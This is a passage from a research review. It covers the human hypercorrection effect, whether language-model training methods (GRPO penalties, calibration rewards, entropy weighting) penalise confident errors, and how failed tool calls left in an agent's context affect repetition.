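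Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn tested this in 2011 by giving people a second chance to answer before showing them the right answer. After a confident error, people were more likely to produce the right answer on the second attempt and to pick it from a list. When they saw the answer, they were more likely to say they had known it all along. Butterfield and Mangels had earlier found that people more often recognised the right answer as familiar after a confident error, and that they remembered familiar answers better.

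In the 2006 experiments, people could type "xxx" when they could think of no plausible answer. They later got only 48 per cent of these questions right in each experiment, well below the figure for low-confidence errors. This fits the same pattern, although guessing may itself have helped people learn the correct answers.

Butterfield and Metcalfe tried to remove the influence of knowledge from their 2001 conference data by using a question's difficulty as a rough measure of how much people knew about its subject. Easier questions produced more confident errors and more corrections. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between confidence and correction was only 0.11, though still statistically significant. They also compared different people's errors on the same question, and the more confident people were more likely to correct theirs.

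Neither analysis rules out prior knowledge as an explanation. A question most people find hard may be about something one participant knows well. And if two people both answer "Glasgow", the more confident one may know more about Scotland.

### Confidence against knowledge

Sitzman and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by varying when people saw the correct answer. They reasoned that if surprise depends on how confident people were, it should fade as people forget their confidence, while their knowledge of a topic such as Scotland should stay the same.

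In the first two experiments by Sitzman and colleagues, students saw the right answer either immediately or about six minutes later. The delay did not weaken the effect, whether the retest came the same day or 48 hours later. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, Fazio's 2010 dissertation, also found that delaying feedback did not reduce it. Sitzman and colleagues' third experiment extended the delay to 25 minutes and asked students to recall their confidence ratings. When ratings of zero were excluded, students came within ten points of their original rating 95 per cent of the time with immediate feedback and 66 per cent with delayed feedback. The correlation between confidence and correction was nearly the same in both conditions, at 0.21 with immediate feedback and 0.19 with delayed feedback.

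This is weaker evidence against surprise than it seems, because people can be surprised without remembering their confidence rating, as long as they still hold the belief. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will be surprised to see "Canberra" 25 minutes later, even if they have forgotten whether they rated their confidence at 80 or 95.

The last experiment directly compared how well confidence and prior knowledge predicted correction. After seeing each correct answer, 32 students rated how much they had known it all along, from 1 ("that's new to me") to 7. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with later correction, compared with 0.27 for confidence. In a statistical model that included both, each extra point on the knowledge scale raised the odds of a correction by 76 per cent with immediate feedback and 87 per cent with delayed feedback. An equivalent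 rise in confidence raised the odds by about 13 per cent with delayed feedback and had no significant effect with immediate feedback.

The difficulty of the questions gives further support to the role of knowledge. These are the averages for errors that received immediate feedback:

| Question | Errors corrected | "Knew it all along" (1 to 7) | Confidence in the error (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
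| Easy | 80% | 4.4 | 16 |
| Medium | 57% | 3.2 | 16 |
| Hard | 26% | 2.0 | 13 |

Students corrected three times as many of their errors on easy questions as on hard ones, although they had been about equally confident in both. So correction rates can differ widely without much difference in confidence.

However, the comparison gave the knowledge ratings an advantage. Students gave them after seeing the answer, so an answer that seemed easy to remember may also have seemed like one they had known. An effect of confidence was also hard to detect, because 78 per cent of the errors in this experiment had confidence ratings below 25, and only 7 per cent had ratings of 75 or more. Some of the lowest ratings may be for questions that students left blank, since they did not have to answer every question.

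Sitzman and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is the main reason people correct confident errors more often, and that confidence mostly reflects that knowledge. They still allow a role for attention, since people may attend more closely to corrections in subjects they know. The evidence for prior knowledge is stronger than the evidence that confidence has an effect of its own, but prior knowledge doesn't explain why people miss tones.

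### How large is the prediction error?

Metcalfe noted in her 2017 review that confident errors feel more surprising than hesitant ones but tend to be closer to the correct answer. This makes it unclear whether their prediction error is large or small.

The answer depends on what the learner is predicting. Suppose two people name Glasgow as the capital of Scotland, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. If they are predicting whether they will be right, the outcome is 0 for both, and their prediction errors are −0.9 and −0.2. The delta rule then gives the confident person the larger change. Abraham and colleagues use this definition when they describe finding out that a confident answer is wrong as a large negative prediction error.

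But people may also be predicting what the answer will be. Someone who expects a large Scottish city and sees "Edinburgh" makes only a small prediction error, while someone with no idea might expect almost anything and would make a larger one. Measured this way, prediction errors should often be smaller for confident mistakes, so the delta rule would predict less learning from those mistakes.

Some memory experiments support the first measure. *Knowledge Is Power* reports that people remembered events better after an unexpected kind of feedback, even though the events were neither novel nor distinctive. The paper attributes this improvement to prediction error and links it to the hypercorrection effect.

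Surprise and prior knowledge may also help memory separately. In four experiments, *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* tested people's memory of whether an object had been expected or surprising in its scene. They did best with objects that were highly expected or highly surprising, and worst with those in between. A correction after a confident error might benefit from both effects, because "wrong" is a surprise and "Edinburgh" fits what the person already knows. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments used pictures and tested memory of whether objects had been expected.

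Prior knowledge of the answer can't fully explain why people correct confident errors more often. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) found that people also learned false feedback better after confident errors, and they can't have already known an answer that was false. Knowing the subject might still make a false answer easier to remember.

### Trick questions and remembered errors

In *Beyond Hypercorrection*, Griffiths and Higham questioned whether confidence and surprise matter as much as other psychologists had assumed. They gave students multiple-choice questions, showed them the right answers and later asked the same questions without options. Some were ordinary, including the one about Australia's capital. Others contained a trick, such as "How many of each type of animal did Moses take onto the Ark?", where the answer is none because the ark was Noah's.

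People who don't notice that a question is a trick usually give the obvious answer with confidence. Sometimes, though, they suspect a trick but can't work out what it is. A student told that beer comes from a brewery and asked what a ginnery produces may distrust "gin" but choose it anyway, with little confidence, when the correct answer is cotton. Griffiths and Higham ran a survey to find out which trick questions people answered with confidence and which made them suspicious, and then tested 39 students.

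| Type of question | Average confidence in errors | Surprise at the answer (1 to 5) | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 2.9 | 60% |
| Trick that people tend to miss | 87% | 3.8 | 60% |
| Trick that people tend to suspect | 54% | 3.2 | 69% |

Students corrected most errors on the questions where they had been least confident. They had also spent longer on these questions, nearly 16 seconds compared with 13 for ordinary ones. Griffiths and Higham think this extra effort made the answers more memorable.

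The answers to trick questions may also be easier to work out again. Once someone has realized that the ark wasn't Moses's, they can infer the answer, zero, without remembering it, whereas someone asked for the capital of Australia has to remember "Canberra".

Griffiths and Higham found that neither confidence nor surprise predicted correction, but they compared students' overall averages. Their analysis shows that generally confident students did not correct more errors than others. The hypercorrection effect is about which of their own errors people correct, so the analysis doesn't test it. The best predictor was whether students remembered the feedback, which is nearly the same as knowing the right answer.

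On ordinary questions, students again corrected more of their confident errors than of their other errors, although this was statistically significant only in an earlier experiment with 20 students. Fazio's dissertation also compared individual questions and found that tricky ones did not cause the hypercorrection effect. Griffiths and Higham's work is best read as showing a limit on the effect, which is that with some questions people learn as well from errors they were unsure of as from confident ones.

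Their earlier experiment also shows how hard it is to test whether confidence causes correction. The researchers asked students to give reasons for half of their answers, because a 1980 study had found that this raised confidence. Many students wrote only "I just guessed" or "I don't know", and their confidence didn't change. The other evidence relies on confidence people already had, so it can't show that making someone more confident in a mistake would help them correct it.

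Iwaki, Takahashi and Kaneko (2024), in *How does error correction occur during lexical learning?*, offer another explanation. They asked people to pronounce Japanese idioms, corrected their errors and tested them again five minutes later. People again corrected more of their confident errors, but only if they could recall what they had first said. Showing them their errors again along with the correction also helped. Iwaki and colleagues conclude that people store the error and the correction together, as the recursive reminding account holds, and that better attention to the correction can't explain the effect by itself.

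In Butterfield and Metcalfe's 2001 conference data, however, the effect was just as strong when people left the old error out of their three answers (a correlation of 0.41) as when they included it (0.37). The tests differed in that Iwaki and colleagues asked people to recall their errors, while Butterfield and Metcalfe asked for three possible answers. Somebody can remember having said "Sydney" without listing it as a possibility. Butterfield and Metcalfe's analysis also included only 29 people, so the role of remembering the error is still unclear.

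### Older adults

The hypercorrection effect is weaker in older adults. Butterfield and Metcalfe mention early evidence that older people were more likely than younger ones to repeat their confident errors, perhaps because they found old memories harder to override.

A later experiment with brain recordings found a different reason for the smaller gap between older adults' correction of confident and low-confidence errors. Older adults corrected their confident errors as often as young adults did, but they corrected more of their low-confidence ones. Young adults showed a strong P3a mainly when they saw the answer after a confident error. Older adults also showed one after low-confidence errors, and they learned the answers whether or not these were familiar, so they seem to have paid attention to all the corrections.

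A weak hypercorrection effect therefore does not necessarily indicate poor learning. The effect is the difference between how often people correct confident errors and how often they correct less confident ones, so a person who corrected every error would show no effect. Two participants in Butterfield and Metcalfe's first tone experiment corrected all their errors.

### In the classroom and after a week

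Most of these experiments used trivia, but the effect also occurs with course material. In *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom*, students on an introductory horticulture course answered questions on the material, saw the right answers and later took a test. They corrected a larger share of their confident errors than of their less confident ones. Students who already knew more tended to be more confident and to correct their errors more effectively, as the prior-knowledge explanation predicts.

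The Learning Scientists' *Confident and Wrong* takes the research on hypercorrection as a reason to let students make errors, so that teachers can correct them. Going over an exam is good advice, but the hypercorrection studies don't show that students should make more mistakes, because they compare confident errors with hesitant ones rather than with error-free study. The case for letting students make errors depends on the guessing experiments, which did compare errors with error-free study.

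Teachers also need corrections to last longer than five minutes. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), Andrew Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people science questions, showed them the right answers, and retested half of them immediately and half a week later. Both groups corrected a larger share of their confident errors than of their less confident ones, but the group retested after a week corrected fewer errors overall. Sitzman and colleagues saw a similar decline over a shorter time. With immediate feedback, their students corrected 65 per cent of their errors on the same day, while another group corrected 51 per cent after 48 hours.

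Butler and colleagues also looked at the errors that people failed to correct after a week. The more confident people had been in one of these errors, the more likely they were to give the same wrong answer again. Interference theory was right on this point, because a confident error is a strong memory that the correction doesn't erase. People who remember "Canberra" can reject "Sydney" when they think of it, but if they forget "Canberra", "Sydney" is still the first answer that comes to mind.

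## Whether training should penalise confident errors more

People are more likely to correct an error if they were confident in it, which might suggest that training should correct a model's confident mistakes most strongly. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) propose such a penalty in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, but they base it on how models behave in training rather than on psychology. Ordinary training already responds to confidence, though differently in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning.

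### One correction after two kinds of error

Suppose the training text gives the right answer to a question, and the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.05. In one case, the model is nearly sure of a wrong answer, at 0.90, and assigns the remaining 0.05 to another wrong answer. In the other case, its most likely wrong answer has only 0.40, and eleven other wrong answers have 0.05 each.

The loss is about 3.0 in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the right answer. The right answer's logit also rises by the same 0.95. But training lowers the logit of each wrong answer by that answer's own probability, so the confident error loses 0.90 and the hesitant one 0.40. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

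| | Confident case: right answer | Confident case: error | Hesitant case: right answer | Hesitant case: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| After one update | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| After two updates | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The first update raises the probability of the right answer by 0.19 after the confident error and by 0.09 after the hesitant one, although the trainer treats both errors the same way. Yet the model would still give the confident error two times in three. One update therefore resembles hypercorrection in that the confident error gets the larger correction, but people usually correct such an error fully after seeing the answer once. A second update makes the right answer more likely than the error in both cases, so the outcome depends heavily on the size of the steps and how often the trainer repeats them. Real steps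 are far smaller, but the probability of the right answer would still rise about 1.6 times as fast at first after the confident error.

The example gives the right answer the same starting probability in both cases. People often partly know the right answer when they make a confident error, but a model that assigns a probability of 0.90 to Glasgow as the capital of Scotland can assign Edinburgh at most 0.10. Even from 0.10, one update would raise Edinburgh's probability only to 0.40.

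### How group scores treat a common error

Reinforcement learning often has only a penalty to apply. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out its size for the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. If a share p of the model's answers to a question are right, the rewards have an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p)). A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so its advantage is

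(0 − p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p)) = −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

The penalty for a wrong answer is 3 when the model's success rate on a question is 0.9, 1 when it is 0.5, and 0.33 when it is 0.1. The heaviest penalties therefore fall on slips in questions that the model nearly always gets right. If the model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten and the right answer once, each wrong answer receives a ninth of the penalty for a slip, so the more confident error is penalised less.

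GRPO gives each instance of a common error a smaller penalty, but there are more instances to penalise. A derivation in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) implies that the penalties in a group of G answers, k of them right, add up to √(k × (G − k)). In a group of ten, a single wrong answer gets a penalty of 3, while nine wrong answers get 0.33 each, for the same total. So GRPO neither neglects common errors nor singles them out.

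Rare successes get the same extra weight as rare errors. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a single right answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half the group is right. If the model guessed that single answer by luck, training strongly reinforces the guess. Clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move a probability, hardly reduces the effect.

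### A penalty that grows with confidence

Xu and colleagues noticed that during GRPO training some wrong answers become much more likely than they were in the original model. They argue that these errors take probability away from other lines of reasoning, some of which would lead to the right answer. Their method leaves the advantages of right answers alone and changes the penalty on wrong ones:

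new penalty = usual penalty × (1 + a × softplus(c))

Here c is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability in the original model, and a, normally 1, sets the strength. Softplus(c) is log(1 + e^c), a smooth curve that is close to 0 when c is very negative and close to c when c is large.

| What training has done to the error | c | Extra term, softplus(c) | Penalty multiplied by (a = 1) |
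|---|---|---|---|
| Made it 7.4 times as likely | 2 | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| Left it unchanged | 0 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| Made it a twentieth as likely | −3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Three models were trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on 500 problems from MATH and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
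| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 63.0 | 93.5 | 26.7 |
| | GRPO | 73.4 | 91.3 | 33.7 |
| | GRPO with the new penalty | 74.2 | 94.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 60.2 | 90.6 | 19.6 |
| | GRPO | 69.4 | 88.6 | 29.8 |
| | GRPO with the new penalty | 70.1 | 91.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 48.1 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| | GRPO | 52.9 | 79.3 | 7.0 |
| | GRPO with the new penalty | 54.1 | 81.5 | 8.2 |

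With a single attempt, the gains are about one point, which is within the margin of error. With 32 attempts, the gains on MATH are 2.2 to 3.0 points over five training runs and look real, but those on AIME amount to less than one problem. For the Llama model, the new penalty recovered only part of the variety lost under GRPO. When Xu and colleagues added the penalty to *DAPO*, which already protects variety in other ways, the gains on MATH with 32 attempts shrank to between 1.2 and 1.7 points.

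The method bases its extra penalty on how much training has increased the model's confidence in a wrong answer, rather than on the confidence itself. If the original model gave a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and still does, c is 0 and the extra term is 0.69. If training has raised the frequency of another wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.74 per cent, c is 2 and the extra term is 2.13. Extra penalties on such rare answers also risk the squeezing effect. The new factor multiplies the usual penalty, so the square-root scaling remains. An error with c = 0 on a question with a success rate of 0.9 gets a penalty of 3 × 1.69, or about 5.1, while one with c = 2 on a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets about 1.0.

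It isn't certain that confidence explains the gains. Xu and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 500 tokens, a c of 2 becomes 0.004, and the extra term is 0.695 instead of the 0.693 for an unchanged error. Unless training shifts the probability of the average token a great deal, the method raises every penalty by close to 70 per cent. Zhu and colleagues had already found that training preserves variety better when wrong answers count for more than right ones, so a uniform increase might have worked as well, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. They did try a version that adds nothing for errors that training has left unchanged or made less likely. On MATH it reached 93.1 per cent with 32 attempts, between plain GRPO and the full method, which is some evidence that it matters which errors get the extra penalty.

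### When the right answer surprises the model

Fine-tuning a model on a surprising correction can also change its answers to other questions. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text made odd statements about hurricanes and ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data. After learning the vermilion text, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

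They could predict this spread from the probability the model gave to the keyword before training. The keyword spread to unrelated questions when that probability was below about 0.001, and hardly spread when it was higher. The pattern held in three families of models and appeared after only three presentations of a text. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's input without changing the weights.

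Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise caused the spread by taking the 48 texts that had spread most and adding intermediate statements that made the keyword easier to predict. The typical spread fell by 75 per cent in one model and by 50 per cent in two others, and the models still learned the original text. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Surprise can't be the only cause, because *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that facts that conflict with a model's knowledge spread more than mundane facts, but also more than randomly jumbled ones.

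A model may give a token in the training text a low probability because it strongly favours another token or because it spreads its probability over many. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, separated these cases by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low only in the first. They call tokens in the first case "confident conflicts". These tokens produce very large updates, which can overwrite unrelated abilities. When Diao and colleagues left them out of the loss, the damage to general abilities nearly disappeared.

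Their method keeps such tokens but multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the two-case example, the weights would be about 0.13 for the confident error and 0.72 for the hesitant one. The model would then learn less from the confident error, since one update would raise the right answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.06 in the confident case and to 0.11 in the hesitant case.

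Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their average scores on general tests by 3.2 to 6.0 points, while the weighted version lowered them by 1.0 to 3.9. The weighted version's average scores in mathematics were at most a point lower than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

Diao and colleagues' method deals with different material from Xu and colleagues', so the two results need not conflict. Xu and colleagues penalise answers that a checker has marked wrong. Diao and colleagues used solutions from a larger model, where a token that differs from the learner's prediction may only be a different wording. Their example is a text that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron". Entropy can't distinguish a harmless preference for "ball" from a firm belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the weighting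 would also weaken a correction that the model needs.

### Rewards for stating doubt

A different approach is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being calibrated, which means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no reason for this, because a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, a measure known as the Brier score:

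reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That highest average is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

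Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was 63.0 per cent accurate, and the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1 per cent and the gap was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward narrowed it to 0.21.

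Penalising confident errors more heavily worked, but it mostly taught the model to state less confidence in its errors rather than to correct them. People who show hypercorrection, by contrast, learn the right answer.

Too heavy a penalty can do harm. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled the squared term. With that change, the best average reward for an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right is 0.3 × (2 × 0.3 − 1) = −0.12. A reply that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns more, at 0. The same holds for every question the model has less than a 50 per cent chance of getting right.

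They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights this way. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 39–53 per cent, depending on difficulty, to almost zero, while on another it barely changed. On questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent for the easiest and from 21 to 10 per cent for the hardest. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the undoubled term, accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary training on all three sets of questions. Tan and colleagues proved that a safe reward function must, among other conditions, reward a right answer stated with no confidence at least as much as a wrong one.

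Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests based on accuracy also reward unwarranted guessing. In their scheme, as Tan and colleagues describe it, a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Every wrong answer receives the same penalty, and confidence affects only the decision whether to answer.

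Dividing by the standard deviation can undo this kind of training. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the probability that changing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its predictions missed the actual frequencies by an average of 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Once most predictions are high, an unexpected outcome spreads the scores widely, and dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

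All these rewards use a number that the model states or predicts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one that uses the model's own probability for the option it chose:

reward = outcome − probability

A wrong choice that had a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.9, and one at 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.1. This penalty is the delta rule's prediction error used as a reward, and it comes closer than Xu and colleagues' c to penalising confidence itself. On average, it changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score. But it suits choices from a short list better than long solutions, whose exact wording always has a tiny probability.

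The wording of an answer would be a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models expressed doubt in only 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A trainer who used wording to identify confident errors would therefore select about three quarters of all errors.

### What a test of hypercorrection would need

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether language models correct confident errors more often. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) comes closest, because it combined corrective feedback with confidence ratings. Six models read some word pairs and completed others themselves. Later they classified the second word of a pair as their own or one they had read, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Feedback raised accuracy from 38 to 57 per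 cent for the models' own words, but lowered it from 76 to 57 per cent for words they had read. It also lowered their confidence, which did not predict accuracy in this delayed test.

The experiment examined memory for sources and changed no weights, so it can't show what happens when a trainer corrects a confident error. It suggests that a test should not rely on ratings alone, since a high rating may be a poor measure of how firmly a model holds an answer.

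One explanation for the effect in people is that a surprising correction draws more attention. Ordinary training has no counterpart to this, because a model uses the same amount of computation to process an expected token and a surprising one, and only the size of the update differs. The "attention" component of a language model is unrelated and determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. A trainer could imitate the human effect by giving surprising corrections extra weight, but the results of Sun and colleagues and of Diao and colleagues suggest that this would increase the damage to other knowledge.

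The explanation from prior knowledge might apply to models, but none of these experiments tested whether a model's confident errors are closer to the truth than its hesitant ones. A trainer could test this by excluding the model's first answer and checking how often its next choice is right, much as Metcalfe and Finn gave people a second attempt. To isolate the effect of confidence, the trainer would need to compare confident and hesitant errors for which the right answer started with the same probability. The trainer would fine-tune the model once on each correction, then ask the questions again in different words. The arithmetic of the two cases already predicts some advantage for confident errors, so only a larger advantage would need another explanation.

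## Leaving failed attempts in a model's context

A model can also receive a correction in its input, with no change to its weights. This happens constantly in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a web browser. Suppose an agent tries to create a calendar entry for "3 May", but the calendar accepts only dates like 2026-05-03. The call fails with an error message. The software running the agent usually adds the failed call and the message to the model's context (the text it reads) and has the model continue.

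Leaving a failed call and its error message in the context can make a small model more likely to repeat the call, although developers expect the message to prevent this.

### Why small models repeat a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office with twelve tools. A program turned correct calls into wrong ones, for instance by leaving out an argument or misnaming a tool. Gumaan then measured how likely each model was to write the wrong call before and after its context recorded the failure:

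change = log(probability after the failure) − log(probability before it)

The change was positive in all six models, whereas it would have been negative if the record had worked as intended. It averaged 17.4, or 1.03 per token, which means a typical token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable.

Gumaan also compared four possible next calls: the failed one, the right one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The last column of the table shows how often a model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always chose its most probable next token. Before the failure, no model would have written any of these calls.

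| Model | Weights | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The rates behind these averages differ widely between model families. The largest SmolLM2 model would have repeated more than a quarter of the failed calls exactly, while two smaller models from other families would have repeated none.

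To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the tool had received the call. The failed call still became much more probable, and this accounted for 83 per cent of the total rise. Most of the effect therefore came from having the text of the call in the context. The real error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because it often repeated the names of the tool and the argument.

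In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. The error message did make the faulty program a little less probable, but having the program in the context had a far larger effect.

Copying is often useful for predicting text, because names, phrases and lines of code tend to recur within a document. The right call also became more probable after the failure, since it shared most of its tokens with the wrong one, but the wrong call's probability rose much more.

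### Describing, forbidding and deleting the failure

A one-word error message and a long one with a hint about the right argument had about the same effect as the original. Repetition became more likely when the message quoted the failed call, and when the same call failed a second or third time. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not change the probability of repetition.

Replacing the call with a short description, such as "an argument to the calendar tool was badly formatted", removed 76 per cent of the rise. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call rather than from the wording of the description.

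Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, make its own mistakes on 24 tasks, with up to six steps each. The model always chose its most probable next token. The test included a ban, in which the software stopped the model from writing a call that had already failed.

| What the software did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
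|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and banned the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting failed attempts caused by far the most repetition. It restored the exact context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most probable token will then write the same call again. If the model chose tokens with some randomness, a retry could turn out differently, as separate attempts do in reinforcement learning. The result is therefore a reason not to delete failures when a model runs with little or no randomness.

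The instruction did not reliably reduce repetition, but the model solved four more tasks with it, though the experiment doesn't show why. The description and the ban reduced repetition, but the model solved no more tasks with them. Many failures had causes other than repetition. In 18 per cent of its actions, for example, the model wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, when it should have called a tool. In one run with the ban, the model kept making the same wrong call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. These calls didn't count as repeats, but they were no closer to a solution.

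### Does a failed attempt spoil the next one?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, had recommended clearing the context before a retry. Yang's model assumes that an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. If it fails, the record of the failure contaminates the context, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

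p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

Yang applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1 per cent of a set of software problems at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If every attempt had the same 76.1 per cent chance of success, the agent should have solved 98.6 per cent within three, which is 17.4 points more than it did. The formula gives a p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, of 11.3 per cent. Assuming eight steps per attempt, each step would be 7.1 times as likely to fail after contamination as before it.

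The model fits the data almost perfectly, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2 per cent that the model reproduces. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the problems left after a first attempt are mostly the hard ones, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed even with a clean context.

Yang's comparison data support this. Another agent, which started every attempt afresh, solved 33.2 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five. If every attempt at every problem had the same 33.2 per cent chance of success, the agent would have solved 86.7 per cent within five. That is a gap of 37 points, although no earlier failures were in context to contaminate later attempts. Yang attributes this gap to differences in difficulty between problems, which could equally explain the first gap.

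Yang also proves that clearing the context always helps, assuming that a failed attempt in the context makes the next one worse and that each attempt in a clean context is independent of the last. The second assumption did not hold for Gumaan's agent, whose retries in a clean context mostly repeated the first attempt.

### Larger models

Within each model family Gumaan tested, the probability rose less in the larger models because they copied less. The six results can't be used to predict the model size at which the effect ends. A line through them reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan did not test any of the leading models.

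There is some evidence of repetition in models with 8 billion weights. The model of this size that Hübotter and colleagues used for self-distillation also repeated a failed program's result more often when the program was in its input.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger models. At each turn, a model had to look up a number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers filled the earlier turns with their own answers, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but became less accurate as the share of wrong ones grew. Nothing marked those answers as wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a correction.

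Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Removing the earlier turns helped the other models too.

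*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52 per cent) without outside help. The paper reports that an earlier recovery can also help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, although agents that recover once may be more capable or have easier tasks. The study did not include runs with the failures removed, so it can't show whether keeping them in context helped.

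Contrary to Yang, Ji (2025) recommends in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* leaving failed actions in the context, because they make a model less likely to repeat them. The advice is based on building the agent Manus with leading models, but Ji gives no measurements. Ji also warns that models imitate patterns in their context, and suggests breaking up those patterns with small variations in wording and format.

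Language models can use a single piece of negative feedback. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which the rule reversed without warning. Accuracy dropped to almost zero on the first trial after the change, then rose on the next trial to about 80 per cent for the models and over 90 per cent for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models scored higher than people on a card-sorting task in which the rule also changes.

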